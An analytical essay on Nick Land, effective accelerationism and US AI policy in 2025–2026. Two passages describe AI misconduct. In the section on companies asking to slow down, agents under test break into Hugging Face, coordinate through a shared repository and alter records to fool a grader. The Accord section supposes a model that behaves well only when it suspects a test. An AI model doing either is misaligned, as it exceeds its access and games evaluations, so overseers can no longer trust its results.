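A New Yorker profile of Land, published in March 2026, describes a party for him at a San Francisco mansion, his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. David Holz, who founded the image-generating company Midjourney, hosted it, and Richard Craib, who runs a hedge fund that trades using AI, had flown Land in from Shanghai. About a hundred people came, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Land met Curtis Yarvin for the first time, and on stage they found little to say to each other. Afterwards a mostly young crowd followed Land to a fire pit and asked him what would happen next. The reporter heard nothing particularly right-wing in their questions.

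One guest, the musician Grimes, asked whether people could direct AI toward human ends and said she felt an urge "to make it stop". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful.

### What Land says about AI and his own influence

In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land says he has "no idea" how much influence he has in the technology industry and is not in regular contact with anyone there. He thinks Flynn and Carlson are wrong to imagine that he had a drug-fuelled idea and passed it to Silicon Valley. In his view, "that stuff is coming back to us" from the future, which is his old claim that capitalism is an invasion by an AI that does not exist yet. If he were right, engineers could carry out his predictions without reading him, so no evidence about who read what could count against his claim.

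Land is pleased with how AI has turned out. He told Compact that nobody knows what is going on inside a large language model, because developers train it instead of programming it. He regards this as a triumph of bottom-up technology over central design, and he praised neural networks for the same reason in 1994. The New World quotes him saying that language models are best at the "squishy stuff" people thought machines could never do. He expects people in distress to confide in chatbots, and families to buy robots to look after elderly relatives.

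In Monica Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (Spectator, October 2025), Land says that the present acceleration is not progress, and calls it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He adds that the only agency people still have is "alignment", by which he means cooperating with the process. AI researchers use the word to mean making AI act as people intend.

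Land is relaxed about his allies' aims. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê asked him about Deleuze and Guattari's dislike of capitalism, and Land replied that he didn't care what they had wanted. He also discussed some American communists who hope that capitalism will speed up and make human labour obsolete. He disagrees with them about where this leads, but if they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". By that test, effective accelerationists are also his allies, whatever future they hope for.

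### The evidence for his influence

The best evidence comes from Andreessen. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 lists Land among its "patron saints", and Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* quotes a passage that credits Land with the idea of the "techno-capital machine", the combination of technology and markets. The New Yorker reports that Andreessen has also called Land his favourite philosopher. The movement's other main text, Verdon and bayeslord's *Notes*, credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

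People in Silicon Valley also told the New Yorker that a growing number of reading groups were studying Land. The New Atlantis describes how technology workers had already looked for new ideas after the 2016 election, when many Americans began to blame their industry for the country's troubles. One group blamed progressive institutions and read Land and Yarvin. Others campaigned against the harms of social media, founded a movement to study the causes of progress, or went into San Francisco politics.

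This evidence shows that some important people admire Land, but not that the industry follows him. Andreessen's list of patron saints has more than fifty names, including Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Andy Warhol. A party in Land's honour attracts people who already like him, so it isn't evidence of what the rest of the industry thinks. Muhammad (2025), in *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism*, describes Land as influential "in some Silicon Valley circles", which fits the evidence better than Flynn's "huge".

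### What the borrowers left out

Andreessen took Land's phrase and reversed its meaning. He writes in his manifesto that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" because it works for us, whereas Land expects it to replace us. The essay that QOSHE reposted treats this as the main difference between the two kinds of accelerationism. The contrast fits Andreessen better than e/acc's founders, who are closer to Land in their indifference to the human body, though they too promise a universe full of conscious life.

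Breland's *Merchants of Death* traces the origins of effective accelerationism (e/acc) to Land and notes that its current supporters distance themselves from him. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as "rubbish" and a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism. The summary of Andreessen and Ellis's philosophy podcast episode, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), traces e/acc to thermodynamics and does not mention Land.

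People can accept part of Land's theory without the rest. Someone who believes that the market is an intelligence and that political restraint only hampers it will want less regulation, whether or not they expect human extinction. But they could have got those beliefs from Hayek. Land's most distinctive claim is that machines will supersede us and that nobody should mind, and few industry leaders say this in public.

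When Noys asked in November 2025 why anyone should "kick the corpse" of accelerationism, he meant the movement that aimed at a postcapitalist future, which has faded, especially on the left. His remark is weaker evidence against Land's influence than it sounds, because Land's new readers do not want to leave capitalism.

### Older sources of the industry's outlook

In the mid-1990s the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron coined the term "Californian ideology" for a mixture of hippie individualism, faith in technology and free-market economics. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, trace the outlook of today's technology billionaires to it. In 1994 Land appeared in a BBC documentary with Bill Gates and writers from the circle around the magazine Wired. According to Compact, his main claim there, that power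 was moving from central command to networks, was much like theirs. He also reviewed *Out of Control*, a book on self-organising systems by Wired's executive editor, Kevin Kelly. Land may therefore have got some of the ideas he shares with Silicon Valley from there.

Kelly's book also suggests an ordinary source for the religious tone that alarmed Flynn. Kelly was a born-again Christian, and he thought that engineers who wanted creative machines would have to give up control of them, as God had given up control of human beings.

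The Extropians were a Californian group that formed in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More. Most were libertarians, and they wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits. They took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, and Verdon's company has a similar name, Extropic. Evans (2025) describes the Warwick group's accelerationism as a nihilist version of Extropianism. If he is right, effective accelerationists have restored the hope that Land removed from Extropianism.

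The idea of runaway machine intelligence also has well-known sources outside Warwick. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, the year before Land's "Meltdown". In 2005 Kurzweil forecast a singularity around 2045, in which people would merge with their machines. He helped to start the annual Singularity Summit with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met Thiel through the conference in 2010, and he became one of their first investors. OpenAI, whose founding Sam Altman partly credits to Yudkowsky, started in 2015, and Anthropic followed in 2021. All three companies existed before e/acc was publicly launched in May 2022, and their known influences come from Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's circles.

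Libertarian economics gave investors a reason to distrust regulation long before they read Land, so an investor who sounds like Land may simply have read Friedrich Hayek. Harper's (2015) quotes the web page of Blake Masters, who wrote the bestseller *Zero to One* with Thiel, describing himself as a libertarian, a Hayekian and an aspiring rationalist. Land read the same economists. He told Lê that Hayek is "the guy" for his understanding of order that nobody designed, and he ranks Ludwig von Mises's *Human Action* even higher as a system.

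Thiel thinks technology outside computing has slowed since the 1970s. In 2011 his investment firm complained, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters," and the economist Tyler Cowen published *The Great Stagnation* the same year. In *Zero to One*, Thiel blamed "indefinite optimism", the habit of expecting a better future without planning one. His view is closer to Srnicek and Williams's complaint about endless versions of the same phone than to the young Land's belief that capitalism was already out of control.

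Thiel may have influenced Land more than Land influenced him. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible", and Land quoted the line three years later in *The Dark Enlightenment*. In 2025 Thiel lectured on the Antichrist, arguing that fear of technology could lead to a world government that keeps humanity stagnant and mediocre. Land's "Human Security System" has a similar role in his theory, but Land told *Compact* that Thiel still thinks in secular terms and lacks a biblical sense of time.

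Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have all recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, whose future is nothing like Land's. In them, superintelligent machines look after people in a society without money. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls the series the best picture of a future with human-level AI. Banks was a socialist who detested the very rich, and Boucher and McAvan think his admirers use his work to excuse disruption now in return for abundance later. Since these recommendations don't show that Silicon Valley is socialist, we should be equally cautious about treating Andreessen's tribute to Land as evidence of Land's influence.

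### Yarvin's contacts

Yuk Hui's 2017 e-flux essay *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* described Thiel as a king and Yarvin and Land as his knights. The description fits Yarvin better than Land. Thiel's and Andreessen's funds both invested in Yarvin's software company, Tlon. When Yarvin spoke at a veterans' lodge in Los Angeles in February 2020, the New Yorker's reporter saw Thiel slip in through the back door. Yarvin attended a gala for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Chicago Booth.

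During Trump's first term, Prospect repeated a claim that Yarvin had access to Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, but Yarvin denied ever communicating with him. Prospect added that Land had no such access.

The clearest sign of influence on an official is a remark by J. D. Vance, now vice-president. In a 2021 podcast he mentioned Yarvin by name, then said that Trump should dismiss every mid-level bureaucrat and civil servant and "replace them with our people". In 2012 Yarvin had proposed retiring all government employees. Even here Yarvin's influence is partial, since Trump had already signed an order in October 2020 to make many civil servants easier to dismiss. Vance was also talking about government, so his remark is not evidence of where the industry gets its ideas on AI.

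Land had told neoreactionaries to give up on politics and look for a way out, but people much like them then came close to power through an election victory. He told Compact that Trump's return was "a shock" and had made him rethink his ideas.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer an explanation of the industry's outlook that does not depend on Land. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements:

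- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings by technology;
- extropianism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a singularity;
- cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through space;
- rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in membership, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and use the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction to justify building dangerous AI. In their view, people who want to accelerate AI and those who fear it belong to the same family of movements. Torres applied this argument to e/acc in Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*.

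Boucher and McAvan, who accept the thesis, put effective altruism and longtermism at its core and find the reasoning alarming. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁸ lives,

which outweighs any harm a project could do to the 8 billion people alive today. Someone who reasons like this could excuse almost anything. But the calculation does not favour speed, since it also supports the kind of long delay that Bostrom defended in 2003.

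Critics object that the acronym lumps together people who oppose one another. Ozy Brennan complains in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that it treats separate philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Danyl McLauchlan, a New Zealand writer, says effective altruists who mainly want to help the poor are astonished to be accused of a eugenic conspiracy.

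The thesis is partly right about the movements' shared origins. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropians' online discussions in the 1990s, and accelerationists and their opponents often agree that AI will soon decide humanity's future. But the thesis is a poor guide to what people want now, because many rationalists want to halt the development that accelerationists want to speed up. Andreessen also lumps his opponents together. His manifesto's list of enemy ideas includes both "existential risk", the concern of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and "tech ethics", which is Gebru's field.

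### What the industry's leaders write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) lists 19 people who direct or finance the largest AI companies and identifies 32 blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. It analyses 14 of these, two by each of the seven most active authors: Altman, Andreessen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

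He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He marked sentences that expressed or contradicted it, and the ways authors responded to worries about AI. Each mark counts for one or two points, depending on how central the idea is. A 2,000-word text with six two-point sentences and four one-point sentences has 16 points, or 8 per thousand words. A text's score is its points in favour minus its points against.

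The average text leaned moderately toward the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided in its favour, and his manifesto was the only text that acknowledged no concerns. The other 13 acknowledged risks but managed or justified them in ways that favoured technology. Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promised a near-utopian future and described technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress. Land would agree about the inevitability, but he expects no utopia for humans.

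Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pérez-Urbina connects the recent rise in enthusiasm with technical breakthroughs, a rush of investment, competition with China and a reaction against the safety debate of 2023. He studied attitudes rather than reading habits, so his results cannot rule out Land's influence, but the causes he suggests could explain the change without it.

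The scores also depend on his choice of weights, and two texts are too few to show how a person's beliefs have changed. Altman published both of his texts in 2024, one on who would control AI and the other on the prosperity it would bring. The text on prosperity scored far higher, but Altman was probably writing for different readers.

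## How far has accelerationism shaped AI policy?

Marc Andreessen, who listed Land among the patron saints of his manifesto, now sits on President Donald Trump's science council. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has repealed federal safety rules for AI and tried to stop the states from writing their own. When AI companies warned of danger in 2026, Trump responded with a voluntary agreement. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls this an "accelerationist AI doctrine", which is a fair description of the policy. But an official can want AI companies to move fast because he believes in speed, because his allies own the companies, or because he fears that China will overtake them. Accelerationism has shaped the policy only if the belief in speed changed it in ways the other motives would not have.

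### OpenAI's board and California's bill

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out had ties to effective altruism, and effective accelerationists on X saw the dismissal as an attempt by cautious people to stop AI. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days.

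Accelerationists celebrated Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, but they had little to do with it. OpenAI was about to let its staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Microsoft had promised them all jobs. The board had not accused Altman of moving too fast.

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued over catastrophic harm. Andreessen's firm, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later wrote that his company had been "ambivalent". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size rather than by how dangerous their use was. A year later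 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents.

Andreessen's firm had both accelerationist beliefs and investments to defend when it opposed the California bill. Google and Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, though Google did not share those beliefs.

### Clearing the rules in 2025

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?* credits the speech with setting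 the tone for the administration's first year, when officials tended to treat talk of safety as a cover for censorship or for companies trying to keep out competitors.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 proposals. Many would speed up AI, for example by making data-centre permits quicker to get. The plan also encouraged developers to release models that anyone can download. But it called for research into how AI systems work internally, government tests of advanced models for national-security dangers, and checks on people who order synthetic DNA. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among its enemy ideas, but the White House evidently took some of those dangers seriously.

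That month the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states regulating AI for ten years. In December Trump tried to get much the same result without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He argued that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so in 2026 the White House also proposed that Congress do so. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary of the proposal, notes that the plan would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

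The dispute over state AI laws helps distinguish accelerationist theory from what companies want. Verdon wants many experiments side by side, and Land wants people to be free to leave one state for another. Separate state laws fit both ideas better than a single federal rule does, but a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one set of rules. Accelerationists can answer that a California law binds developers in every state, so the states are not running separate experiments. That is partly true, but the demand for a single national standard still seems to come more from the industry's interests than from accelerationist theory.

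### Mythos and the review order

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic built a model called Mythos and decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The model alarmed bankers and the White House. Officials prepared an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Some had talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

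Trump invited the heads of the companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it a few hours before, when some were already travelling. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until earlier that year, had phoned him that morning. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and thought he could accept it. But the night before the ceremony, he began to worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also called to object. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* quotes Musk's denial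 and says Meta also disputed the story, so the evidence is strongest for Sacks's call. Within the industry, OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones it covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Like the May draft, the signed version rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

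Sacks and industry leaders had warned that three months was an eternity in AI and that China would race ahead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of China and release a new model every three months. A 90-day review would delay each release by three months and cut the lead in released models to five months. The lead wouldn't keep shrinking with each new model, because a company can train the next one while officials examine the last. A 30-day review would leave a seven-month lead, and a review held during the company's own testing might cause no delay at all.

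The harm to the companies is easier to see, since each could lose up to three months of sales on every new model. Sacks made a better argument when he warned that the review might later become compulsory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly complained that the final order would give officials more ways to control AI under the "fiction of 'voluntarism'".

Later events gave that worry some support. In August officials met the leading companies at the White House to settle how the reviews would work, and the government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September groups that want more regulation also asked for the rules, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress could not write good laws without seeing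 them.

### The companies ask to slow down

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, because they expected to find the answers there. They had coordinated through a software repository they could all access, and they later altered records of what they had done to try to trick the automatic grader.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not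 yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, when models were too weak to do much harm or to teach researchers much about the danger. By 2026 he thought AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe and have outsiders check it, not to stop training them.

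Amodei promised to give independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic. He wanted regulation that covered every leading American company, including those unwilling to cooperate. He also asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on their pace, as Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Land had also noticed that politics moves more slowly than technology, but he concluded that nobody could do anything about it.

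Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Critics asked what Amodei stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted his warning about a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. *The American Conservative* said his rules would create a cartel, because only rich companies could afford to comply. Whether they would depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and spare smaller competitors, and SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If small companies are exempt,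 a slowdown lets them catch up, which a company protecting its lead would not want.

Trump quickly rejected calls to slow AI and described the people making them as a negative force, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone at a conference. "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax," Trump told the audience, adding that robots would not take over the world. He suggested that those who spread the fear were helping his political opponents or China. He also conceded that "we have to do things, and we have to do them prudently" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

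Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent the same day because investors feared a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. A 3.4 percent fall from $5 trillion, a value Nvidia first reached in 2025, is a loss of $170 billion.

### What the Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of 308 words. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company that signed is supposed to set up four layers of control:

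1. It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

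The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which may one day become law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared it unfavourably with the promises AI companies made under Biden, which were also voluntary but included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

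Suppose an auditor finds that a new model behaves well only when it suspects a test. The auditor tells the board's committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. But the committee decides when it is fixed, and none of the four layers requires the company to delay the release or tell the public. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that such arrangements leave evaluators open to pressure.

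Amodei got the outside evaluators he had asked for, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and noted that new generations of models now arrive within weeks.

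On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The FTC also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, so the administration has not stopped using existing law.

### How investors reached the president

Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors. During Trump's first year back in office, he was the president's chief adviser on AI and built AI policy on the idea that China was a greater threat than any catastrophe AI might cause. He then left the White House but became co-chair of the science council, whose members include Andreessen, Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, another *All-In* host. Trump called AI fears a hoax at the podcast's own conference, three days after the hosts had spent much of an episode presenting the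 alarm over Coxon as an organised campaign by "doomers".

A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to many kinds of experts and that talking to technology leaders has widened America's lead. The Mythos episode partly supports his account, since bankers and security officials had persuaded the White House to consider a review. But Sacks reached Trump by phone on the morning of the signing, and the officials who had drafted the order did not know he was calling.

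Other officials attacked the people issuing the warnings. In September the Department of War, Trump's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its head, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thinks officials were trying to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. Effective accelerationists have mocked effective altruism since 2022, and the administration has clearly adopted their target, though Hegseth also had his own dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

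### What the super PACs bought

Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are the main backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of the year. A rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's fundraising arm collected $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

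Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. In November 2025 the attack seemed to help him, because it drew attention to a candidate who was well behind in a crowded field (Weigel (2025), *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain his defeat.

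The table shows the two networks' results in the November 2026 elections, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Network | Aim | Spending | Congressional candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

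Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but these rates are a poor guide to which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its riskier candidates lost. It and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Wiener, the author of SB 1047. But Democrats were winning across the country for many reasons, so neither result is clear evidence of what voters think about AI.

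Leading the Future's advertising reflected little of Andreessen's manifesto. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of its first advertisements praised a Texas Republican for supporting Trump and "American technology investment" without mentioning AI. The group's announcement promised to support candidates who would create jobs and protect families (Leading the Future, 2025). The organisers evidently did not think a call for acceleration would appeal to voters. After the primaries, both networks largely held back. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis that found only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races.

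The industry may have gained more from the threat of spending than from the spending itself. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to propose an AI law, and a count of the industry's victories would not include that decision.

### Who opposes the policy

Polls have gone against the administration's policy from the start. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. After Coxon's resignation, a Politico poll found that 63 percent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The pollster David Shor found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even when the question mentioned the risk from China. The newsletter thezvi, which is sympathetic to the warnings, quotes these results but adds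 that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 percent of voters in November's exit polls called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This is compatible with voters caring more about prices, because people can call an issue a major factor when a pollster asks about it even if another issue matters more to them.

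Much of the anger is about data centres, and HR NEWS attributes it more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about the technology. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio used the issue to beat Republican incumbents. People who help stop a data centre because of their electricity bills also slow AI, though they may have no opinion about superintelligence.

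Trump's supporters are divided over AI policy. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that the president's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented the technology industry. Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child safety campaigners. Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican senator, played a leading role in a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. According to an account that thezvi reproduces, senators of both parties wanted new laws and tougher liability for developers. Most also worried about China, but one argued that a government as controlling as China's would never allow rogue AI.

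The opponents do not trust one another either. Hauser, a progressive critic, argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) that safety groups would accept remedies they dislike if they really believed humanity was in danger. Conservatives who oppose Trump's policy may also oppose Amodei's because they fear a cartel. Together these groups are a majority, but they have not agreed on a law.

### Belief, profit or rivalry with China?

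Each of the three motives would lead officials to make somewhat different choices, so it helps to compare them with what the administration did.

| Decision | Would a believer in speed want it? | Would it suit most AI businesses? | Would it help against China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding state AI laws | Partly, since it means fewer rules but less variety | Yes | Perhaps slightly |
| Planning a review of models after Mythos | No | No, though OpenAI broadly accepted it | Yes, by protecting American networks |
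| Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Penalising Anthropic for limits on military use | No | No | Yes, in the administration's view |

In the last decision in the table, from early 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on how the military could use its models. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries. Land and Verdon want the state to leave capital alone, so an administration that followed either of them would not punish a company for its terms of sale.

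Fear of China explains the plan to review models and the punishment of Anthropic, but not the chip sales. Hyams (2026) argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that a government truly afraid of China would not sell it the chips. Sacks and Huang defend the sales by arguing that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Chinese suppliers and stop depending on American technology. Yet the administration also took a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that money mattered too. Hyams is on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI rules, but the sales are documented.

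He also doubts that a slowdown would let China win. By an estimate he cites, Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and much of their progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies release new models later, Chinese companies have less to copy. This argument supports a delay of a few months better than a pause of several years, when Chinese companies could build more chips and find methods of their own.

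Belief and profit are harder to separate, because in the table they nearly always favor the same position. Andreessen would probably oppose a long review both as the author of the manifesto and as an investor. The two can be told apart when someone's opinion costs him money. Coxon gave up his job. Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while people were so worried about safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Both acted against their interests for the sake of caution. Nobody in Trump's circle is known to have lost money for the sake of speed. The accelerationists may still be sincere, since they have had no occasion to choose between belief and profit, but profit would have led them to the same position.

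The AI companies do not all have the same interests either. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors and loses business if they slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI might welcome a pause that also bound their rivals, and Musk rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Brockman had funded the main campaign against AI regulation, but he signed the Accord for OpenAI, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. In September, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million from the campaign.

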